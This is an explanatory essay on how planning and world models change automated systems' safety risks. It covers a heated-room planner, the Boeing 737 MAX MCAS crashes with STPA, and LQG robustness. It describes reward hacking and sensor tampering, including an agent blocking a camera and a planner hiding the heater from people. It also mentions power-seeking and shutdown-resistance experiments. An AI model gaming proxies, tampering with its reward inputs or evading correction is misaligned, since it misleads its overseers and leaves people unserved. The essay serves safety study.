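# How planning and world-modelling change the safety risk of automated systems

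## Controllers, world models and planners, and two ways to analyse their hazards

An automated system measures something about its surroundings and acts on them without waiting for a person. The simplest systems, such as thermostats, apply a fixed rule to a reading. A planning system predicts the results of several courses of action and takes the one with the best predicted result. Autopilots, self-driving cars and AI agents (programs built around a language model that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) fall at various points between a fixed rule and open-ended planning. Where a system falls affects how it can go wrong. A fixed rule does harm when the rule is bad, a part breaks, or conditions differ from what the designer expected. A planner can do harm in all those ways, and it can also find a harmful course of action that no designer thought of.

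Two professions study these failures. Control engineers have worked for decades on the safety of aircraft, power systems and robots. Alignment researchers, a newer group, study whether AI systems pursue what their designers want. The two groups use different terms and tend to catch different faults. The example of a heated room is enough to introduce most of the ideas from both fields.

### Feedback control

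*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a control engineering textbook, starts with a household furnace. A thermostat measures the room's temperature and compares it with a target, called the setpoint. It opens the gas valve when the reading falls a little below the target and shuts it when the reading climbs a little above. Feedback control means measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target and acting by a fixed rule to reduce the difference. The thermostat has no representation of walls, weather or people, but it can still compensate for an open window because the draught changes the temperature reading.

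The chapter works out how much this buys for a simplified car, in which each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill grade takes away 5 mph. A controller that sets the throttle once for 65 mph and ignores the speedometer drops to 60 on a 1% hill. A controller that sets the throttle to ten times the gap between wanted and measured speed loses about 0.05 mph to the same hill, 101 times less, with no map of the road. (It also settles about 1% under the target on the flat, which engineers fix by nudging the setpoint up.)

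An engineer can turn up that multiplier only so far. Real cars and furnaces take time to respond, and too strong a correction can make the error worse, as happens when a public-address system squeals. The engineer therefore first has to establish stability, which the *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to another control textbook, defines as bounded disturbances giving bounded errors. The next goals are to follow the target closely, resist disturbances, and do both even when the designer's equations are somewhat wrong.

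Plain feedback also responds only to errors that have already occurred, so engineers add prediction where they can. A power station's controller can raise steam before demand rises, because the daily cycle is well known, and many controllers include a term that extrapolates the error from its current slope. Neither method involves comparing alternative actions.

The thermostat's rule responds to a temperature reading, which may not be what people care about. If the thermostat is in a living room with a roaring fire, anyone working in the study will be cold. A footnote in the textbook chapter tells a story, possibly untrue, about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap. A planner could also find a way to lower the reading without cooling the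 batch, but a thermostat could not.

### World models and planners

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical scores, the standard description of a planner's problem is the Markov decision process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) sets out this description and its assumptions. At each time step, the world is in some state and the system takes an action. For a heated room, the state might include the air temperature, the position of a portable heater and the temperature of the sensor. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ follows when the system takes action a in state s. With the furnace on in a cold room, T might be 0.9 for "warm within the hour" and 0.1 for "still cool, because somebody opened a window". Each state also has a reward, and the system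 chooses actions to maximise the expected total reward.

The formalism assumes that time comes in steps, that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the probabilities do not change over time. It also assumes that a designer can attach rewards to states so that the largest total corresponds to a finished task. Everitt and colleagues wrote their paper to question this last assumption, and many of alignment researchers' concerns start from the same doubt.

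A real system seldom has access to the true state or the true probabilities, so it relies on observations and on whatever its designers or its training supplied about how things change. A world model is used in place of the true state and probabilities. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model that turns the history of observations and actions into an internal state, then gives, for each possible action, a probability distribution over the next internal state, observation, reward and safety cost. A policy, by contrast, maps a situation directly to an action, as a thermostat's rule does, and a value function summarises the whole expected future in one number. To plan, the system runs the world model forward on a sequence of H actions, adds up the predicted scores, repeats this for other sequences, and keeps the best one. H is the planning horizon,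 the number of steps ahead over which the system counts consequences.

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) finds that the phrase "world model" is currently also applied to video generators, physics simulators and systems that choose a robot's next movement. It traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason with small-scale models of reality. A video generator that produces beautiful but physically impossible flames is of little use to a planner. The predictions that matter for safety have the form "if this action, then that result", because a system cannot compare possible actions without them.

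The comparison can happen during training instead of while the system runs. A policy that learned from imagined trajectories may never use the world model again, as Wang and colleagues point out, but it can still carry that model's errors. According to *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), ordinary reinforcement learning that maximises total reward over a whole task approximately solves the planning problem in advance. An agent can therefore carry out a plan with no visible search inside it, which makes it harder to tell whether it plans.

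### Warming the sensor

For example, a planner might control the furnace and a household robot in a room that is at 15°C and has a target of 20°C. Each hour, it loses points equal to the gap between the sensor's reading and the target, plus the energy used. Heating the room scores −3 an hour. Moving a small heater beside the sensor scores −6 once, and warming the sensor then scores −0.5 an hour.

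| Hours counted | Heat the room | Move the heater, then warm the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −6 |
| 2 | −6 | −6.5 |
| 3 | −9 | −7 |
| 8 | −24 | −9.5 |

A planner that looks one or two hours ahead heats the room, but one that looks three hours ahead warms the sensor instead and leaves the people cold. Replanning every hour doesn't change what the planner with the shorter horizon does. It makes the same comparison each time, so it keeps heating the room all winter.

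The score was faulty from the start, and the two-hour horizon only hid this. The horizon at which the fault appears depends on the penalty for the trick. Over H hours, heating the room incurs a penalty of 3H and the sensor plan incurs 6 + 0.5(H − 1), so the two are equal at H = 2.2. If the penalty for moving the heater were 20, they would be equal at H = 7.8, and an eight-hour planner would be the first to choose the sensor plan. Many systems have no fixed horizon and instead multiply the score by a discount factor, γ, for each further step into the future. Setting γ to 0 gives the one-hour planner. With no limit on the horizon, heating this room remains the better plan as long as γ is below about 0.55. A designer who wants to rely on a short horizon therefore needs some idea of the smallest penalty any trick would incur, and can't estimate this for tricks nobody has thought of.

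Suppose the world model treats the reading as equal to the room's temperature and doesn't include a sensor in a particular place where a heater could warm it. The planner then predicts that moving the heater would bring a penalty of 6 and no benefit, so it heats the room whether its horizon is three hours or three hundred. A thermostat gives the same protection more simply, because it doesn't compare sequences of actions or look ahead.

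Leaving things out of a model can also be unsafe. The same model cannot represent a sensor that somebody has left beside a fire, so the planner would let the study freeze just as the thermostat did. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem as a gap between what suffices for the task and what suffices for safety, because a model can hold everything it needs to predict reward and still lack the variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. Their survey describes models of this kind, such as that of the game-playing program MuZero, which predicts what is useful for its search and does not try to reconstruct the scene.

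Bolting the heater to the floor also removes the bad plan, without changing the model or the horizon. What a system's actions can affect is separate from what its model represents and how far ahead it plans, though words like "intelligent" and "agentic" tend to lump the three together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the reach of an agent's actions "efficacy" and grade it from E.0 to E.5, by how much the agent can change and in what sort of environment. An agent with a small set of actions in the physical world gets E.3, the same grade as one with complete control of a simulation. Adding or removing tools can change an agent's grade even when the underlying model stays the same.

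All three fixes have drawbacks. For example, a planner that looks only two hours ahead cannot warm the house in advance of a cold night, and a heater bolted in place cannot help someone who is ill in another room.

The sensor's reading is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what the designers want, which is warm people. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not intend. Farquhar and colleagues divide it by the number of steps involved. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, neither of which is enough alone. The heater example is a multi-step hack, since moving the heater achieves nothing until the warming starts. In a similar experiment of theirs, set in a small grid world where the reward depended on a camera,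 an agent could collect double the reward by blocking the camera first, and it learned to do so under ordinary reinforcement learning. Reward hacking also occurs in coding agents, and *SpecBench* (2026) found that it gets worse as the program they have to write gets longer.

Everitt and colleagues' narrower term for what happens in the heated room is tampering with the input to the reward function. The system changes how the sensor reading relates to the facts that matter, beyond the variation its designers allowed for. They imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. They argue that such tampering may become an instrumental goal, something a system pursues because it helps with other goals. They add that an agent that chooses its actions using the same observations that feed its reward loses useful information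 when it corrupts them, which gives it a reason not to tamper. The planner in the heated room has little such reason, because once the reading sits at 20 it needs no information about the air.

### Capability and autonomy

A person approving each of the planner's actions would probably ask why the heater was moving toward the sensor. That protection does not depend on the planner's capability. Capability is how well a system can reach the goals people give it, and over how wide a range of tasks. Autonomy is how much the system does, for how long and with what access, before a person decides anything.

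Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has a lot if it works through sums in the background unsupervised. The paper names five levels after the user's role, in order of increasing autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator does most of the planning, while an observer can do little beyond using an emergency stop.

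Industry has begun to use the distinction. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme at ExxonMobil that gives every agent two grades, one for what it can do and one for what the company authorises it to do. The capability grade limits the permission grade, and how far below that limit an agent operates depends on the damage it could do, the chance of undoing that damage and who is accountable for it. For example, people can roll back a coding agent's changes to a repository but not a command sent to a chemical process. Most agents are expected to work at the three lowest of the scheme's five permission levels, where people still start, carry out or supervise the work.

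Other work separates autonomy from ability less clearly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without outside direction, which makes it partly a matter of ability, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. The permission sense is more useful for studying accidents because operators can change permissions quickly. However, it assumes that the system stays within its permissions. A fixed-rule controller cannot search for a way around them, but a planner with enough reach and a detailed enough model can evaluate one as it would any other sequence of actions.

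### Two questions about the same room

A control engineer asks whether the controller keeps a described system inside a set of safe states despite bounded disturbances and faults. For the heated room, the requirement might be that the temperature never falls below 12°C as long as the outside air is no colder than −10°C and no more than one window is open. The engineer calculates the heat loss under the worst permitted conditions and checks that the furnace can supply more heat than that.

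Moving systems are harder because an action can break no rule now and still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) treats this problem as the core of the subject. For example, a car accelerating towards a traffic jam has not hit anything yet, but it may soon be unable to stop in time. Engineers therefore have to find the states from which some safe course remains. They can then build a safety filter, a simple verified controller that overrides another controller when the other's next action could make harm unavoidable. *Out of Control* (2025) lists a wider set of tools, including stability analysis, reachability analysis (working out which states a system can get into) and game theory for hostile settings. Where other people share the road or the sky, engineers often model them as opponents who do the worst they can within stated limits.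 In aircraft collision avoidance, those limits cover each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. The safety guarantee holds within the limits, but very pessimistic limits make the machine overly cautious even among well-behaved people.

All of this requires a description of the system's states, its possible actions, the bounds on disturbances, and which states someone has decided are unsafe. If the description treats the sensor's reading as the room's temperature, the engineer will prove that the room stays warm, and the proof will be correct for that description even though the real room is cold. If the description allows the reading to differ from the room's temperature and the heater to move, the same mathematics shows that a cold room is a reachable state. This analysis doesn't require knowing the planner's goal. Some engineers scrutinise the description itself with methods such as STPA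 (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), in which analysts list the control actions that would be unsafe and trace how each could come about.

An alignment researcher asks what the system is in effect trying to achieve, and what it would do to achieve it in situations nobody listed. In the heated room, the system is trying to get a sensor reading of 20 at low cost. The researcher can easily suspect, without a heat-loss equation, that it might warm the sensor or swap it for one stuck at 20. But the researcher cannot determine from this reasoning alone whether such a trick is worthwhile at two hours or at three, or whether the furnace can heat the room adequately at −10°C.

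The alignment researcher also assumes that the system can sensibly be described as pursuing an objective and that it is competent enough to find unusual ways of reaching it. A thermostat's rule pushes towards a reading of 20, but the device has no means of finding the unusual methods that an analyst who looked only at its objective would predict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) guards against that error by separating the study of what a system can do to undermine control, including autonomous planning and oversight evasion, from the study of propensity, meaning how often and why a system uses such abilities.

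Bajcsy and Fisac think control theory and AI each have what the other lacks. Control engineers have rigorous guarantees but depend on hand-built representations and rigid models of human behaviour. AI researchers have rich models of people but no mature way to analyse the loop between a system and its user. In Bajcsy and Fisac's example, a chatbot helps a child prepare food. The instruction "Put it in a bowl" sounds harmless but becomes dangerous if the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A safety filter should catch this a step early, but someone would first have to write down that metal must not go in a microwave, along with every other rule of that kind. Bajcsy and Fisac propose combining generative AI's models of people with control theory's guarantees, and present this as a research programme with most of the technical problems still open.

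### Carlsmith's three conditions

An influential statement of when planning becomes dangerous on a larger scale comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith singles out systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
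- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill don't meet the planning condition. AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the game of Go. Self-driving cars also plan, but Carlsmith doubts that their models are broad enough for strategic awareness. A strategically aware system could predict the results of resisting its own shutdown about as accurately as a person could, and would use that prediction in its plans.

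This combination matters because a system that meets all three conditions and has the wrong objectives would have reason to work against the people correcting it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems at about 5% by 2070, and raised that to more than 10% in May 2022.

The planner in the heated room meets only the planning condition, yet it still leaves people cold. The conditions therefore identify harm that resists correction, a much smaller class than harm in general. Anyone who notices the cold can remove the heater, and the planner's model does not represent a person doing so. If the model did include that person, and the horizon were long enough, hiding the heater would start to score well. Strategic awareness in this sense depends on what the model represents. The definition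 does not include horizon or reach. Carlsmith does not require long-term objectives, and counts a system that can only answer questions as a possible agent. An operator who wants to know how much damage a particular system could do next week has to ask about horizon and reach separately.

Carlsmith also names unclear thinking about concepts like agency and planning as one of the main ways arguments of this type could mislead. The report's description of existing technology has become outdated faster. In 2021 Carlsmith judged that current AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or some of each. By August 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cited experiments on shutdown resistance and autonomous replication, which measured how such abilities emerge for a given model, set of tools, task and budget.

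## The Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic controller with no model of its surroundings

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a function in the flight control computer of the Boeing 737 MAX. It played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people, although it made no predictions and compared no plans.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces MCAS back to the aircraft's engines. In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger, more efficient engines to its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits so low that the new engines had to go further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls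 and loses lift. In one certification manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled back, although the rules require a smooth force. Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings but found that they didn't solve the problem, so it turned to MCAS, software that would push the nose down.

### The rule

MCAS acted on the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust its angle with an electric motor, which they call trimming, so that they don't have to keep pressure on the column. The column itself moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser. MCAS ran through a fixed sequence:

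1. Read the angle of attack from one of the two sensors on the aircraft's nose. The computer switched between left and right from one flight to the next and did not compare them.
2. If the reading was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, run the motor to push the nose down, moving the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.
3. Stop if the pilots used their own trim switches.
4. If the reading was still too high a few seconds later, go back to step 2 with a fresh allowance of 2.5 degrees.

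Lowering the nose lowers the reading from a working sensor, which ends the loop, but a faulty sensor's reading stays high and the loop continues. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each movement, not to the total. If the pilots trimmed back 2 degrees after every movement of 2.5, the stabiliser would end each round half a degree further towards a dive, reaching 2.5 degrees after five rounds. According to a Boeing presentation that the House Committee cites, Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, which is true only if the crew fully undoes every movement.

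### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. It carried a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that a repairer had mis-calibrated, according to Aviation Safety Network. The flight recorder showed that the readings from the aircraft's two sensors differed by about 20 degrees (Australian Aviation, *Indonesia releases preliminary report on Lion Air crash*, 2018). The stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, came on at liftoff and continued for most of the flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, the automatic trim system, MCAS, pushed the nose down for ten seconds and the crew trimmed it back up. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes before the aircraft hit the Java Sea. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that two MCAS activations without any response from the pilot made the column too heavy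 to move.

The same aircraft had behaved much the same way on its previous flight, when a different crew worked through their checklists and used the cut-out switches, which disconnect the trim motor. FlightGlobal reports that this gave them back control and that they flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker still going, a decision the investigators called highly unusual. The continuous stick shaker and the procedure they had used were not recorded in the aircraft's log, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about them. A cockpit alert should have shown that the sensors disagreed, but a software error had tied it to an optional display, and it was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. The final Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

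Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. A false reading from the left sensor set off MCAS four times. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the engines were left at take-off thrust and that the crew found it increasingly difficult, and finally impossible, to oppose MCAS with either the column or the electric trim.

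Investigators disagree about the causes of the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report, which AeroInside summarises in *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, thinks a bird probably broke off the sensor's vane, and says the report left out its evidence for this. The NTSB also wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and thrust, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. The crew's part does little to excuse the design, though, because the NTSB had itself found in 2019 that on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

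### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser 0.6 degrees, according to an internal Boeing document of July 2015 cited by the House Committee. That version worked only at high speed, and only when both the G-force and the angle of attack were high. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Slower air pushes less hard on the stabiliser, so MCAS had to move it further to have the same effect, and the limit is 2.5 degrees in the version of the document dated 30 March 2016. A slow approach to a stall involves no unusual G-force, so the G-force condition couldn't protect the low-speed function from a bad sensor.

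An international panel of regulators found that Boeing had not updated the preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS's expansion to low speeds. According to BNN Bloomberg, engineers told Gates, Miletich and colleagues at the *Seattle Times* that the safety analysis sent to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) understated the system's power and overlooked that MCAS could reset after each response by the pilot. The FAA released a copy of the trim system analysis (Boeing, 2022) with its technical results blacked out, so the public cannot check which figure it contains.

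The FAA's flight-test staff had heard that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but certification engineers and the people who approve pilot training told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not, Courthouse News reports. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and an official who didn't know about the redesign agreed. Boeing says it told regulators about the wider operating range many times.

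### Leveson's view of accidents

The released analysis shows that Boeing's engineers first rated how severe the effects would be if each function was lost or malfunctioned. They then considered what would happen if each part failed, and used fault trees to calculate the probability of dangerous combinations of failures. They had to show that, after any single failure, pilots could still fly and land the aircraft without exceptional skill or strength.

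A severity rating of "catastrophic" for a false activation would have ruled out relying on one sensor, because under FAA guidance a single failure should never lead to a catastrophe. The *Seattle Times* reported that the analysis used "hazardous", one step lower, and that even this rating should have required more than one sensor. The lower rating was based on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond in about four seconds. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. The engineer who described the test asked colleagues whether they should use the higher rating, since some pilots might not be quick enough. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House Committee found no sign that the company ever told the FAA about it.

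Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks looking for failed parts is too narrow a way to study accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. A system has to respect constraints, such as "never push the nose down when the wing is far from a stall", and its software, operators, managers and regulators share the job of enforcing them. An accident happens when their combined control is inadequate, which can happen because a part breaks or because parts that all work as specified interact badly. Leveson also holds that every controller acts on a "process model", its picture of whatever it controls. The term is broader than "world model", because a process model can simply record the present state without predicting anything. The process model in MCAS was little more than one sensor reading and the position of the flaps. The pilots' process model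 was much more detailed but did not include MCAS.

Faulty sensors contributed to both crashes, but the software did what Boeing had specified. A similar problem arose during the redesign. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) reports that an independent board reviewed the new software in May 2019 and found no problems with how the companies had developed it. That review assumed that the requirements for the whole system were complete. A closer safety analysis then led Boeing to change them, adding more cross-checks and redundancy.

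### STPA, step by step

STPA is a procedure based on Leveson's view. Leveson and John Thomas describe it in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), and researchers have since tried it on AI models.

The analysts start by naming the losses they want to prevent, the hazardous states that could lead to them, and the constraints that would rule those states out. For MCAS, the loss is the death of people aboard, and the hazard is a stabiliser so far out of position that the pilots can't hold the nose up. Boeing's requirements already included suitable constraints, stating that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive or have any "objectionable interaction" with the piloting of the aircraft.

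Next they draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands what, and what information comes back. MCAS and the pilots both command the same stabiliser. MCAS gets its information from one sensor, and the pilots get theirs from their instruments, the stick shaker and the feel of the column. The airline, Boeing and the FAA are above both in this structure and control the design, the manuals and the training.

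The third step is to take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA gives four ways:

| How a command can be unsafe | The nose-down command from MCAS |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The aircraft nears a stall with its flaps up and the stabiliser stays still |
| Given when it creates a hazard | The stabiliser moves although the true angle of attack is normal |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The stabiliser moves again just after the pilots have corrected it, or while they are recovering from a dive |
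| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The stabiliser moves beyond the point where the column can hold the nose up |

The pilots' commands get the same treatment. Using the cut-out switches, for example, is unsafe if it comes too late.

Finally, the analysts look for possible causes of each unsafe command. The stabiliser could move at a normal angle of attack because a sensor is bent, broken or badly calibrated, and nothing compares its readings with those of the other sensor. It could move again after a correction because the pilots' trimming resets MCAS. The pilots could reach for the cut-out switches too late because they have never heard of MCAS, and because the bad sensor also triggers the stick shaker and causes false airspeed and altitude readings. The NTSB found that Boeing had considered false activation but had never tested it together with those other alerts.

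These scenarios are easy to find now that investigators have explained the crashes, so the exercise can't show that a team using STPA in 2015 would have found them. Some Boeing engineers did find them without STPA. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot noticed MCAS undoing the pilot's own trim, another asked what a faulty reading would do, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down. A third engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not think this was a safety issue. At a meeting two days later, attendees decided against a redesign to deal with false readings.

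STPA could have added a written record in which each of these questions stayed open until somebody specified a constraint that dealt with it. Boeing would still have needed the simulator to find out how heavy the column becomes and how long a crew has, because STPA doesn't calculate either.

### What alignment analysis adds

Alignment researchers would ask what MCAS was in effect trying to achieve, and the natural answer is a lower reading from whichever sensor it was using. This answer helps by separating the reading from the real angle of attack and predicting that MCAS will keep pushing the nose down for as long as the reading stays high. But an engineer can make the same prediction by following a stuck sensor through the four steps of the rule, and can also work out how far the stabiliser will move.

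Taking the idea of a goal any further starts to give wrong answers, as it does for a thermostat. When the pilots blocked MCAS, it had no other way to lower the angle-of-attack reading and could not search for one. Once the crew on the previous day's flight disconnected the trim motor, MCAS could no longer move the stabilizer. On flight 610, each activation was the same rule running again on the same faulty reading, although the House Committee describes the pilots as battling MCAS for control, which may well be how it felt.

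It wasn't reward hacking either, because MCAS never got a good reading. No movement of the stabiliser could mend a sensor.

A world model might even have helped. Pushing the nose down should reduce the angle of attack, so a controller that predicted this could have detected that the sensor's reading didn't fall as expected, and stopped using it. Comparing the two sensors would have been a much simpler way to find the fault, and would not have needed a model.

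The goals involved in the crashes belonged to people. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013 a group of its employees recorded a worry that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact", and agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing trim system. Boeing replies that it repeatedly told the FAA and its customers about MCAS by name and called it new. Leveson's control structure can account for these goals and decisions because it includes the manufacturer and the regulator, while an analysis of what MCAS was designed to do would miss them.

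### Limits on the harm, and the repair

MCAS could move only one control surface, using a single rule, and pilots could disconnect it with two cockpit switches. It couldn't learn from what the pilots did or affect any other aircraft. But Boeing had installed the same rule throughout the fleet, so after the first crash every 737 MAX remained vulnerable to a faulty sensor until regulators grounded them in March 2019.

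None of this helped the people on the two flights, because the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the crews had minutes to work out what was happening, and nobody outside the aircraft could step in. A simple rule can do that much damage when it controls something powerful enough and people have too little time to correct it.

In its statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing described three changes to MCAS. The system would turn on only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots could not override it with the column. These changes correspond closely to the unsafe commands in the table. Boeing had already used similar limits in an earlier version of MCAS, on the KC-46 tanker for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation, had limited power,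 and let pilots switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

The repair does make MCAS more likely to fail to act when it is needed, because it stays off if the sensors disagree, even if the aircraft really is close to a stall. Boeing had considered the loss of MCAS in 2014, and an internal email rated it as minor if the crew got a warning and major if they didn't.

Such a local repair could work because the danger came from one input, one limit and one reset condition. Once Boeing had changed them, MCAS had no other means of pushing the nose down and no ability to search for one, so engineers could list the remaining ways it could fail and test them. The FAA board still spent from May 2019 to October 2020 studying material from Boeing. Simulator tests revealed a separate problem with processor and memory faults in the flight control computers, and the later software included monitoring between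 the two computers. The board also found that Boeing's integrated safety assessment did not formally cover how the spoilers (panels on the wings) worked together with the trim system and MCAS. It required Boeing to supply that analysis before accepting, in November 2020, that the redesign was safe enough for the aircraft to return to service.

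## Optimal and adaptive control: what happened when controllers were given internal models

A faulty sensor could keep MCAS pushing the nose down because MCAS made no prediction to check the reading against. Since about 1960, engineers have built controllers that do make such predictions, using a mathematical model of the plant (whatever the controller acts on). This model is a simple world model. It introduced a new kind of failure, in which a controller that is optimal for its model can still be unstable on the real machine.

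### How an LQG controller works

The standard design of this type is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. Its model is linear, meaning that effects add up and scale in proportion to their causes. The controller minimizes a quadratic objective, the sum of squared errors and squared effort. In the model, disturbances and sensor noise follow a Gaussian bell curve.

One half of the controller, the Kalman filter, estimates the plant's state, which includes quantities that no sensor measures. An autopilot might measure height but not rate of climb, for example. The filter runs through the same steps over and over:

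1. Use the model, the last estimate and the command just sent to predict the new state.
2. Work out what the sensor should read in that state.
3. Subtract this from the actual reading, and correct the estimate by a fixed multiple of the difference.

The multiple is large if the designer expects strong disturbances and an accurate sensor, and small if the sensor is noisy.

The other half, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), turns the state into a command. The designer chooses how heavily to weight error against effort, then solves an equation for the rule with the lowest expected cost over an unlimited horizon. That rule is a set of fixed multipliers on the state. All the planning therefore happens before the controller starts, and the controller never compares candidate manoeuvres as a self-driving car's planner does. The regulator treats the filter's estimate as the true state, a shortcut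 that Bernhardsson and Åström call the certainty equivalence principle in *Control System Design*. If the model is right, no other controller has a lower expected cost.

### Why engineers trusted it

Engineers who tuned feedback by hand usually worked on one loop at a time. According to Bernhardsson and Åström, LQG was attractive because it automated the design, handled many sensors and actuators at once, and showed the best performance any controller could reach, which engineers could use as a yardstick. Aerospace engineers often had good models to put into it. The theory also guaranteed stability if the plant matched the model.

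In the mid-1970s it looked as though even this condition might not matter much. P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that an LQR controller stays stable if its actuators deliver at least half the expected effect, with no upper limit, even if several are wrong at once. This range of tolerable error in actuator strength is called the controller's gain margin. Safonov and Michael Athans showed that LQR also tolerates a timing error of up to a sixth of a cycle in each actuator. *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) recounts this history.

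Practical results were already less encouraging. In a classified study, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft recommended "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify the design that pure theory had produced. Rosenbrock and McMorran had already complained in 1971 that LQG theory left out the need for an adequate stability margin, which designers using the older methods routinely checked. By 1975, according to Safonov and Fan, most doctoral students in control no longer studied those methods.

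The new margin proofs also applied only when sensors measured every part of the state, so they did not cover a controller that relied on a Kalman filter.

### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins the full LQG controller guarantees. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none." The proof is a plant with two states, x₁ and x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

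dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the command and m is the actuator's true strength, which is set to 1 in the model. The disturbance w has intensity σ and acts equally on both states. The sensor reading y is x₁ plus noise v of intensity 1. Without control, both states grow exponentially. The cost to minimise is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

The optimal regulator sets u to −f times the sum of the two estimated states, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects both estimates at a rate of d times the difference between the actual and predicted readings, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

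Now keep this controller and let m differ from 1. Whether errors die away depends on a fourth-degree polynomial, and stability requires all its coefficients to be positive. Only two of them contain m:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

Solving each for m gives

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

If q and σ are both 60, then f and d are both 10, and m has to lie between 0.92 and 1.01. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The complete test (the Routh–Hurwitz criterion) raises the lower limit to about 0.93 and leaves the upper one at 1.01. The optimal controller therefore becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1% stronger than modelled. At 2% too strong, an error doubles about every 16 time units, whereas without control it would double in less than one.

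The upper limit approaches 1 as q or σ grows. A large q means that the designer cares much more about error than effort, and a large σ means that the designer allows for strong disturbances. Engineers had often used both settings informally to make a system less sensitive. Small values don't solve the problem either, because f and d are always at least 4, so the upper limit never exceeds 1.0625.

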